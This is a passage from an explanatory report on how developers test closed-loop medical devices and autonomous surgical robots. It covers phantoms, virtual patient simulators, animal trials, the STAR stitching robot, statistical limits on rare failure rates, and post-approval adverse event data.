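The developer would need separate arguments for other harms, such as heat damage to the artery or an operation abandoned halfway because the monitor stopped the cutter unnecessarily. The developer also needs to check the figures after the robot goes on sale. If hospitals find that the registration error exceeds its limit in 1 of 50 operations instead of 1 of 200, the developer has to improve the registration or widen the margin, even if the controller has always worked correctly.

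## Testing on benches, animals and simulated patients

The developer would have to get most of the figures in the artery example from tests run before the robot touches a patient. Developers combine several kinds of test because a bench measurement can show how far the cutter strays from its path, but not how far an artery shifts when a patient breathes.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices has a chapter on this testing. The FDA distinguishes verification, which shows that a device meets its specifications, from validation, which shows that the specified design meets the needs of its users and its intended use. An insulin pump that delivers within 5% of the ordered dose may pass verification but fail validation if a 5% error is too large for a small child. The agency also recommends that manufacturers plan test disturbances systematically and stress-test the finished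 device under the worst realistic clinical conditions.

### Bench tests of separate parts

Developers usually test the individual parts first. They compare a sensor's readings with those of a reference instrument, and the dose a pump delivers with the commanded dose. They feed recorded measurements into the controller and check its output. With a surgical robot, they command tool positions and measure the actual positions with an external tracking system. They also time the delay between command and movement, and measure how far a tool moving at full speed travels after they cut the power.

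A part that passes a bench test meets its specification at the loads, speeds and temperatures tested, but it can still fail when combined with other parts that passed. Suppose a glucose sensor reports each value 10 minutes late and insulin needs an hour or more to reach its full effect. Both delays may be within specification, but a controller that ignores them will keep adding insulin while earlier doses are still building up, and glucose will then fall too low. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* argues that tests of individual software functions and their interfaces can't show whether an insulin algorithm is safe, because that depends on how it interacts with the patient's metabolism. The developer therefore also needs to test the algorithm on something that responds as a patient would.

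### Tissue phantoms

Bench tests of surgical robots often use a phantom, an artificial body part made of silicone, plastic or gel. Developers know its exact shape and can make many identical copies. After each trial, they measure the distance between the planned and the actual cut, the force on the surrounding material and the number of attempts the robot needed.

Phantoms can also move. To test a bowel-stitching robot described below, researchers mounted artificial bowel on a motorised stage that imitated 14 breaths a minute with an amplitude of 3 mm. Partway through the task, they deformed the bowel by loosening and tightening the threads that held it.

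Passing a bench test on a phantom shows that the robot can do the task despite the disturbances the developer built in. It doesn't show how the robot would handle bleeding, swelling or healing, and it gives little evidence about scarred or inflamed tissue if the phantom has the same stiffness throughout. The results can also overstate the robot's performance if its developers tuned its camera on the same material.

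### How developers build a virtual patient

An insulin pump or an anaesthesia machine needs a patient that responds to drugs. Developers write equations for that response. A well-known simple example for glucose is the Bergman minimal model:

dG/dt = −(p1 + X) × G + p1 × G_b + D(t)

dX/dt = −p2 × X + p3 × (I − I_b)

G and I are the levels of glucose and insulin in the blood, and G_b and I_b are their resting levels. D(t) is the glucose that arrives from a meal. X is the effect of insulin on glucose, which builds up and fades with a delay. The three parameters differ between people: p1 sets how quickly glucose returns to its resting level without extra insulin, p2 how quickly insulin's effect fades, and p3 how strongly extra insulin adds to that effect. Doubling p3 eventually doubles the effect of the same extra insulin.

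Researchers estimate the parameters by giving volunteers known amounts of glucose and insulin, taking blood samples and finding the values that best reproduce the measurements. Data from many volunteers yield a range for each parameter and show which parameters tend to rise and fall together. A virtual patient is the model with one set of values. To create a cohort, developers draw many sets from the joint distribution, as *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes for a diabetes simulator. Drawing each value separately could combine a child's body weight with an adult's insulin needs. The cohort still won't represent people who differ from all the volunteers, such as patients with kidney failure if the original study excluded them.

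The parameters should also change during a test, as a real patient's response does. If they stay fixed, the virtual patient responds to insulin the same way at 3 a.m. as at noon.

The FDA generally expects the model used to evaluate a device to differ from the one used to design its controller. If both models use the same equations, the test mostly confirms that the controller suits the equations it was designed for. Design models are often simple, whereas an evaluation model can include more organs, other treatments and a wider range of responses.

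The controller should also receive imperfect measurements. A simple sensor model is

y(t) = G(t − d) + b(t) + n(t)

where y is the reading, d the delay, b a slow drift and n random noise. During the test, the controller receives only y, while the developer judges the result by G.

### Real hardware with a simulated patient

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the developer connects the real device to a virtual patient. For example, a pump might infuse into a container on a scale. A computer reads the weight, calculates how the patient would respond to that dose, and uses a signal generator to produce the signal the sensor would pick up from a body. The device uses this signal to set the next dose.

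Connecting the real device to a simulated patient can expose a slow motor, a communication fault or a processor that can't keep up. But the connecting equipment also adds delays and errors. A slow scale could make a good device fail by delaying the simulated response, or help a bad one pass by smoothing out the measured flow from a jerky pump. The FDA recommends that manufacturers measure the accuracy and delay of this equipment and allow for both in their analysis.

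The same arrangement lets a developer measure intervention time by causing a fault at a known moment while a nurse is looking after the simulated patient, and timing the nurse's response. If a device's instructions tell the user to recognise an unsafe condition and step in, the FDA wants test results showing that this is adequate protection. Some manufacturers may have to run this test in a real clinic.

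A pass shows that the actual device, including its delays, can control the simulated patient. The test does not cover anything the equations leave out. It is also slow, because a day of treatment takes a day to test.

### Fully virtual tests and injected faults

In a fully virtual test, models replace the hardware as well. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists the four parts of such a test for insulin delivery: a patient, a sensor with its error, a controller and a pump.

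The main advantage of simulation is speed. According to *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, a computer could simulate 24 hours of closed-loop insulin control in under 2 seconds. At that rate, simulating one day for each of 300 virtual patients would take less than 10 minutes, while a single test bench with real hardware would need 300 days.

Even at that speed, testing every combination of a device's settings can take a long time. The FDA suggests that manufacturers can show that a device meets its specifications for all combinations of its adjustable settings. A device with five settings of ten values each has 100,000 combinations. Testing each for one day in 300 virtual patients would take a single computer 60 million seconds, or almost two years. Developers can share the work among many computers, or test only the combinations they expect to be most dangerous and risk missing one they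 didn't expect.

Virtual tests also let developers introduce faults that would be unethical to introduce in tests on people. This technique, called fault injection, can also be used with real hardware. The FDA distinguishes functional disturbances, such as sensor noise, a lost signal or a failed actuator, from clinical ones, such as another drug that changes the patient's response.

Suppose a glucose sensor freezes at 180 milligrams per decilitre, and the controller responds with 1 extra unit of insulin an hour. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50, a check that detects the frozen signal after 30 minutes limits the extra fall to 25. A check that takes three hours allows an extra fall of 150, enough to endanger almost anyone. The developer would record the time to detection, the insulin delivered by then and the lowest glucose level. The test would be repeated at different times,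 because the same fault is more dangerous during sleep than just after a meal.

Passing a test shows only that the robot can handle the faults on the developer's list. A simulated pump never jams unless someone programs it to, and millions of simulated days without harm do not measure the rate of harm in people.

### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

The best-known set of virtual patients comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008, the FDA accepted their simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control, so developers could go straight from computer tests to human trials.

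The simulated cohort has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its creators sampled the parameters from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The model tracks glucose through the stomach, gut and blood, links glucose to a model of insulin, and includes sensor and pump errors. The review reports that the simulated results agreed with measurements in people.

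*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, a virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin didn't change during the day. The same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. These versions also lacked the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning, so a controller that gave too little insulin before dawn could pass a simulated night but fail with a real patient.

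The 2017 version added both effects, along with a model of sensor error and several types of insulin. Its creators calibrated it with a meal experiment that used three tracers, labelled substances that let researchers follow glucose from different sources. Its simulated days closely matched sensor data from real patients. Researchers have since added long-acting insulins, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, so that the simulator can also represent people who inject insulin several times a day.

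*Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used the older commercial version 3.2, which has 33 virtual patients and no daily change in insulin sensitivity. The paper states that this limits what its tests with several meals can show.

Recent work on learned policies has a similar weakness. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested a controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, with simulated sensor drift and pump delay. It left out the ten available virtual adolescents, although puberty can make insulin needs hard to predict. The tests used Simglucose, a free reimplementation of the 2008 simulator. The paper cites the FDA's acceptance of the simulator as a reason to trust the results, but the FDA accepted the original software, and the reimplementation needs separate evidence.

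The acceptance is also limited to the step before human trials. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in patients. It recommends the simulator for testing extreme situations and stability, and for ruling out approaches that work poorly.

### Virtual patients for anaesthesia and fluids

No simulator for automatic anaesthesia or fluid treatment seems to have a comparable status. *Synthetic biomedical data generation* discusses closed-loop delivery of the anaesthetic propofol, but it presents the artificial pancreas as the prime example of virtual trials for closed-loop devices. Developers in other fields therefore have to justify their own models.

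In a typical propofol model, one set of equations converts the infusion rate into a drug concentration C at the brain, and another converts C into a depth of anaesthesia E:

E = E0 × (1 − C^γ / (C50^γ + C^γ))

E0 is the monitor's reading when the patient is awake, C50 is the concentration that halves it, and γ sets how steeply the effect rises with concentration. In an illustrative case with E0 = 95, γ = 2 and a concentration of 4 micrograms per millilitre, a patient with a C50 of 4 has a reading of about 48, within the usual target range of 40 to 60. A more sensitive patient with a C50 of 3 drops to 34, which is too deep, and a less sensitive one with a C50 of 6 stays at 66, which is too light.

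A closed-loop device would correct the anaesthetic dose for each patient, but the size of a safe correction differs between patients. Corrections that suit the average patient may make a sensitive patient's depth of anaesthesia swing up and down. A test needs to include the whole range of patients to reveal this. It also needs simulated surgical incisions, which can suddenly lighten anaesthesia.

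*Accuracy assessment methods for physiological model selection toward evaluation of closed-loop controlled medical devices* (Bighamian, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) compared two models of blood volume for fluid treatment, using data from sheep that had lost blood and then received fluid. The more detailed model fitted the measurements better. It also predicted more of them correctly when tested on a sheep left out of the fitting. This is a harder test than reproducing known data, but it does not show that the result holds in people.

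### When to trust a simulation

ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, bases the evidence required for a model on the decision the model will inform. The developer states the question, then the model's exact role in answering it, called the context of use. The risk of relying on the model depends on how much it influences the decision compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be.

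A developer might use an insulin simulator to help decide whether to begin a hospital trial. Without animal tests, the decision depends heavily on the simulator, but staff will be watching the participants and can give them sugar. If the simulator were the only evidence for selling the device, an error could harm thousands of people at home, so the developer would need much stronger evidence that the same equations are accurate.

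The FDA refers manufacturers of closed-loop devices to this standard. They should verify that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validate the model by comparing its predictions with data not used to build it. They should also show that processes missing from the model are unlikely to change the result. If the comparison data come from animals, manufacturers should assess whether the model can predict human responses. Earlier versions of the model and good fits to existing data can provide further support.

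Testers should also calculate how uncertain parameters affect the result. For example, a model might assume that each unit of insulin lowers a virtual patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. If the patient starts at 200 and receives 2 units, the model predicts a level of 100. But if the true effect could be up to 30% weaker or stronger, the level could end anywhere between 70 and 130, and doctors generally consider blood sugar low when it is below 70. Reporting only the predicted 100 would hide how close the patient might come to that threshold.

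The FDA also has general guidance on the credibility of computational models in device applications. When it issued the draft, the agency said that weak methods for evaluating models were holding back their use in applications, according to Citeline's *FDA Offers Framework For Assessing Credibility Of Devices Designed With Computational Modeling*. The final version of November 2023 builds on V&V 40 and sorts evidence into eight categories, from checks of the software code to comparisons with whole patient populations. It covers models based on physics or physiology, but not stand-alone machine learning. A neural-network patient model trained on hospital records would therefore need a different justification.

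### Cadavers and live animals

Cadavers let a team test a surgical robot on real human anatomy. The team can operate with the complete system, scan the body afterwards and compare the cuts with the plan. A pass shows that the arms reach the target, the instruments fit and the registration works on real bone. But a cadaver has no pulse, breathing or blood pressure, its tissue may be stiffer than living tissue, and many donors are old. The test also can't show whether a wound would heal.

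Animal tests show how a device works in a living body that bleeds, breathes and heals. The FDA says animal tests of closed-loop devices should address factors that analysis, bench tests or a clinical study cannot evaluate. Manufacturers should justify the choice of species, describe how its responses and their variability differ from those of people, and set criteria for success before testing. They should also account for differences in duration, because a four-hour test on a pig doesn't show what would happen to a patient who needs the device for two weeks.

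Animal tests usually involve few animals, often young and healthy, so a pass shows that the treatment can work in a living body but gives little information about rare failures or sick patients.

The FDA is trying to reduce animal testing. In March 2026, it issued draft guidance for drugs that encourages computer simulations and human cell models, according to TimesLIVE's *US pushes for new methods to replace animal testing* (2026). For closed-loop devices, the agency offers to consider whether another method is equivalent to an animal test. In a comment letter of December 2026 listed by Targeted News Service, the Cure Coalition urged the FDA to define validation and equivalency standards for non-animal tests of surgical robots. Without such standards, a developer has to persuade reviewers each time that a phantom or simulation can replace an animal test.

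### The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) shows how much results can change between a phantom and a living animal. It stitches together two ends of cut bowel, an operation called an anastomosis. An earlier version did this in open surgery and completed 57.8% of stitches without adjustment. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a new version that worked through small openings in the abdomen.

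The robot's camera tracked fluorescent markers on the bowel, and its software planned the stitches in the pauses between breaths, when the tissue was not moving. The operator chose one of two plans. After each stitch, the robot took a new image and suggested a new plan if the tissue had moved more than 3 mm. When a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the position and repeated the stitch.

The researchers first compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel. The surgeons used both hand-held keyhole instruments and a da Vinci robot.

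| Results on artificial bowel | STAR | Hand-held instruments | da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 111 | 139 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Spacing, mean ± standard deviation | 3.05 ± 0.80 mm | 2.28 ± 1.04 mm | 1.58 ± 0.65 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Mean time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

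STAR needed the fewest extra attempts. Whether its stitches were more consistent depends partly on the measure. Saeidi and colleagues divided the variation in stitch spacing by the mean spacing, because closely spaced stitches tend to vary less. Measured in millimetres, the spacing varied less with the da Vinci than with STAR. The surgeons also stitched as they would in a patient, whereas STAR aimed for a spacing of 3 mm.

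The team then used STAR on four live pigs and had a surgeon operate on a fifth with hand-held instruments. The robot placed 86 stitches, of which 29 needed manual adjustment. This rate of 0.34 per stitch was twice the rate on artificial bowel, and it ranged from 4 of 24 stitches in one pig to 11 of 24 in another. The causes, all absent from the tests on artificial bowel, included swollen tissue that didn't fit into the tool's jaw, leaking gas, flexible skin and a tool that bent under load.

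The surgeon repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, a higher rate than STAR's. The difference could easily be due to chance, and one operation can't show how surgeons perform in general. The surgeon finished in about 26 minutes, while STAR took 62 on average.

All the pigs survived the planned week, and the researchers found no observable difference in healing. They then tested the joined bowel at pressures up to 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi). The surgeon's join and two of STAR's withstood that pressure, but the other two STAR joins leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that the robot could match expert surgeons in creating a leak-free join, which is a generous reading of these figures.

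People also supervised the robot more closely in the pig experiment than in the phantom tests. The operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved the firing of the needle, which takes half a second. The experiment therefore supports autonomous stitching when a person checks critical actions, but it provides little evidence about a robot that acts before anyone can stop it.

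*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a recent review, still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example. It attributes STAR's more consistent stitch spacing and size to tests in pigs, but the STAR team measured both on artificial bowel. According to the review, breathing movements and nearby large vessels will probably delay similar robots for chest surgery. Members of the STAR team have since moved on to gallbladder removal with a learned policy.

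## What trials and use after approval can show about rare failures

A trial with four pigs, or even with several hundred patients, can show that a device usually works, but a dangerous failure that occurs once in several thousand treatments will probably not appear. A record without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls as the number of treatments grows.

### The limit after a clean record

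Suppose a device fails with probability p in each procedure, and the outcome of one procedure has no influence on the next. The chance of n procedures without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with such a record at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) almost equals −p when p is small. A confidence of 95% means that a device with a failure rate above the limit would produce a failure-free record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true failure rate has a 95% probability of lying below the limit.

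A surgical robot with a learned policy, for example, completed eight of eight gallbladder procedures on pig organs. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few cases, but the exact equation, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 31% on the failure rate. A robot that failed in 31% of procedures would still have a 5% chance of completing eight in a row.

Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 procedures without a failure. A hospital that performs 300 a year would take a century to do that many, and 100 such hospitals would take a year. If one failure occurs, the number required rises to about 47,000.

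| Procedures | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

Developers can learn more from the same number of procedures if they also count the errors that a person corrected. These errors are more common than injuries, so a few hundred procedures may be enough to estimate their rate. For example, Saeidi and colleagues counted how many of STAR's stitches needed manual adjustment. Developers must still estimate how many of the corrected errors would otherwise have caused an injury.

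### When the limit is too optimistic

The 3/n rule assumes that each procedure is an independent test. But procedures often share a surgeon, a hospital, a batch of sensors or a type of patient. Failures that depend on one of these tend to cluster, with long runs of success in between.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that adds one number to the calculation: λ, the probability that a failure follows directly after another failure. The chance of n successes becomes

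(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ) × p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

When λ equals p, earlier outcomes don't affect later ones and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If failures are independent, a device that fails in 1 of 1,000 procedures has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 procedures without a failure. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of about ten, the chance is 74%. The developer would need about 30,000 procedures without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%.

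In the extreme case, λ = 1, a device that passes the first test in a series passes all the rest. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would therefore have a 0.9999 probability of passing any number of tests, so tests after the first would add no confidence. This can happen if all the tests are easier than real use or if the method for checking results misses failures.

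A trial provides no evidence about the patients it excluded, however many procedures it covers. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 operations without a failure, but the trial excluded patients with scars from earlier surgery, who make up a fifth of those treated in ordinary practice. The upper limit on the failure rate for patients without scars is 1 in 1,000. If the robot fails in 1 of 50 patients with scars, its overall failure rate could be 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048, or about 1 in 200.

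Including a small group in the trial helps only a little. If 150 of the 3,000 patients (5%) are children, the limit for them is 2%.

Software changes also weaken the evidence, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. An update that corrects one error can introduce another, and a retrained policy may behave differently in situations that it handled well before. Strictly, n returns to zero with each new version. To keep the earlier count, a manufacturer has to show that the change cannot affect the failure in question, which is easier for a new screen layout than for a new dosing rule.

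### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Two 1993 papers explain how quickly the required amount of testing becomes impossible as the tolerable failure rate falls. Their examples come mainly from aircraft and nuclear plants, where the tolerable rates are far below 1 in 10,000.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until the first failure would take 114 years. A single failure would also give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

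One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how much the failure rate has dropped as developers corrected errors. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed six errors. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 errors to reach the aviation target. The last would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

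Another shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of them fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers can misunderstand the same requirement or mishandle the same difficult case. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

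Testing cannot easily show that software versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 10,000 hours and that two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate the joint failure rate at 3 in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low. In the artery example, a separate monitor stops the cutter when the controller fails, but both could fail at the same moment if one team wrote both programs with the same mistaken idea of the robot's geometry.

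*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion after examining testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and arguments from good engineering practice. Each method can support claims only up to a certain level of reliability. Combining them supports stronger claims, but for some real applications these would still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Society would then have to accept limited confidence in the system, set a less demanding requirement or not use the system.

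The lowest failure probability that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is feasible. People have often read this work as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 per use, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

Testing is therefore feasible for many surgical robots. Showing that a robot has at most 1 serious failure in 10,000 one-hour operations takes about 30,000 hours of operation without one, which 100 robots can collect in a year or less. Devices that many people use day and night are closer to the aviation problem. If 500,000 people wear the same insulin pump, they use it for about 4.4 billion hours a year. A software fault that occurs once in 10 million hours would affect about 440 of them a year, but a developer would need 30 million hours without the fault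 to rule out a higher rate.

Simulation can supply hours on that scale. At the speed of the insulin simulators described above, which run a day in 2 seconds, one computer could simulate 10 billion hours in about 26 years, and 100 computers could do it in just over three months. But Littlewood and Strigini observe that the result is only as trustworthy as the simulated environment and the program that judges whether each outcome is correct.

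### Adding prior evidence

The 3/n calculation leaves out anything known about a device before the first test. A developer may already have verified its software, tested a simple automatic cut-off and studied similar machines. Bayesian methods take this evidence into account. The assessor uses it to judge how probable different failure rates are, then revises those probabilities after each test result.

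Without useful prior evidence, a Bayesian analysis is no more reassuring than the 3/n bound. If the assessor initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after n procedures without a failure, the probability that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A device that has completed 1,000 procedures without a failure would have roughly even odds of completing another 1,000 without one.

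The difficulty is that few assessors can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. Of all the prior beliefs that fit this statement, the method then uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n clean tests, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required limit p is at least

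θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

provided that p is higher than ε. The second term in the denominator represents the possibility that the device missed its design goal and is just worse than the required limit. Each clean test makes this possibility less likely.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatal event to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more of them per mile than human drivers. A conventional calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

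The same formula applies to a surgical robot. Suppose the required limit is 1 failure in 1,000 procedures and the design goal is 1 in 10,000. The conventional calculation requires about 3,000 procedures without a failure. With 90% prior confidence that the robot meets the design goal, about 830 are enough, but with 10% confidence, about 5,700 are needed.

The result then depends heavily on the source of the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, developed and verified in the same way, turned out to be free of safety faults. There is little such evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turns out to be false. A company that wants to sell a robot also has a reason to choose a high θ, because a higher θ shortens the trial that the formula requires.

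As a further safeguard, the method never lets failure-free tests support a limit stricter than the design goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about anything better. When failures do occur, this conservative method can require far more testing than the alternatives. In one of the car examples, with 43 fatal events, it required more than ten times as many miles.

It can also estimate how many more clean miles a car needs after a software change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles before an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more. With 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and with 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than for a new car with a 90% chance of meeting the design goal, because a vague belief that the update did no harm is weaker evidence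 than a well-founded belief that the car meets the goal.

These calculations still treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this as well. In their examples, the assessor gives a 5% probability that failures cluster. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in the system grows, levels off and eventually falls towards zero, because an extremely long clean record begins to suggest easy tests more than a safe system. To make such a record useful again, the developer has to show that the tests were varied and that the checks would have caught a failure.

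### Automatic insulin delivery

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested Control-IQ, an automatic insulin system that runs on the t:slim X2 pump. The 168 participants were 14 to 71 years old. The researchers randomly assigned 112 of them to the automatic system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing.

The main measure was the share of time glucose spent between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. In the automatic group it rose from 61% before the trial to 71% during it, while in the other group it stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 14 points. People in the automatic group also spent slightly less time with low glucose. The evidence for better glucose control is strong because every participant contributed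 months of readings.

The evidence on dangerous events is much weaker. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person needs help from someone else. One person in the automatic group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin.

The automatic group accumulated about 56 patient-years (112 people for half a year each) with no severe hypoglycaemia. For events spread over time, the 3/n rule becomes 3 divided by the time observed, so the data are compatible with a rate of up to 5.4 events per 100 patient-years. A controller that acts every five minutes makes almost 6 million dosing decisions in that time, but this count should not be used as n because the decisions are not independent. Hundreds of decisions a day involve the same person, the same pump and often the same sensor, so a fault in any of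 these can affect a long run of doses.

Registries follow far more people than trials. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis in young people* (Karges et al., 2025) used records of 13,922 people aged 2 to 20, about half of whom had automatic insulin delivery. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred 5.59 times per 100 patient-years with automatic delivery and 6.63 times without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ketoacidosis was more common with automatic delivery, at 1.74 events per 100 patient-years compared with 0.96 without it.

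A trial the size of the one by Brown and colleagues had almost no chance of detecting this difference. At the registry's rates, the expected number of ketoacidosis cases was about one in its automatic group and 0.3 in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need roughly 3,500 patient-years in each group, or 7,000 people per group for six months.

In the registry, doctors and families chose the treatment, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. A causal link is still plausible. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so a patient can run short within hours when a tube blocks or comes loose. The controller may respond to rising glucose by increasing the dose, but the insulin never reaches the patient, and a user who trusts the controller may be slower to check the tube. The difference was largest among young people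 with poor long-term glucose control, for whom an average from a trial would be least informative.

By contrast, Graham and colleagues (2024) followed about 3,000 users of Control-IQ in the United States and reported lower rates of both severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis than in historical data. But those earlier patients had different sensors, training and general care, so the comparison is weaker than one between people treated in the same period. It is still unclear whether automatic delivery raises the risk of ketoacidosis, and the answer may depend on the age group and on how closely users watch for a blocked tube.

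### Automatic anaesthesia

Trials of automatic anaesthesia are also a good way to measure how closely a system controls anaesthetic depth, but a poor way to measure rare harm. Puri and colleagues (2016), in *A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System*, randomly assigned 242 patients to automatic or manual control of the anaesthetic propofol. The automatic system used an index of brain activity with a target of 50, and kept patients within 10 points of that target for 81% of the time, compared with 55% under manual control.

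Fewer trials have measured how patients fare afterwards. *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten et al., 2020) reports a trial of 90 patients aged 60 or over. A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point test of thinking and memory had fallen by 1 point in the manual group and had not changed in the automatic group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0 to 3 points, so the benefit may be negligible. Because several automatic systems worked together, the trial could not show which of them was responsible for any benefit.

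The most feared failure in this field is accidental awareness, in which a patient is conscious during surgery and may be unable to move or speak. A national audit in Britain and Ireland estimated in 2014 that patients report it after about 1 in 19,000 general anaesthetics, although studies that question every patient find it more often. If about 120 patients in the trial by Puri and colleagues had automatic control and none was aware, the upper limit on the rate of awareness would be 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Showing that an automatic system's rate is no higher than 1 in 19,000 would take about 57,000 anaesthetics with no cases.

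These trials were also too small to measure deaths, strokes from prolonged low blood pressure, or the effect of a pump sticking or a sensor coming loose at a critical moment. Research teams watch their equipment closely, so they may correct faults that might hurt a patient in an ordinary operating room.

### Reports and recalls after approval

Once thousands of people use a device, rare failures begin to occur often enough to count. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE.

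A count of reports does not give a failure rate. If R is the number of reports, N the number of procedures and s the share of failures that people report, the failure rate is

p = R / (N × s)

The database shows how many failures were reported, but not how many operations were performed or what share of failures were reported. Suppose it holds 50 reports of a robot cutting in the wrong place. If surgeons performed 100,000 operations and reported half of the failures, the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If they performed 20,000 operations and reported one failure in twenty, the rate is 1 in 20.

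*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) covers these reports from 2000 to 2013 and counts 10,624 events involving surgical robots, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Most of the rest were malfunctions without reported harm. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the events, electrical sparks occurred in 10.5%, and instruments moved unintentionally in 8.6%.

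The researchers had to take the number of operations from other sources to calculate a rate. They estimated about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures from 2007 on, with little change from year to year. Reported harm per procedure was higher in heart, chest, head and neck surgery than in gynaecology and urology. The difference may be due as much to harder operations and sicker patients as to the robot, since a death reported during robotic surgery was not necessarily caused by the robot.

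The true rate could be higher because of under-reporting. *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (Cooper et al., 2013) compared the database with court records and news stories and found eight cases that companies had reported incorrectly, late or not at all. Publicity can raise the count by prompting people to report old cases. Nearly all these robots were teleoperated, so the figures cannot be used as the failure rate of a robot that acts alone.

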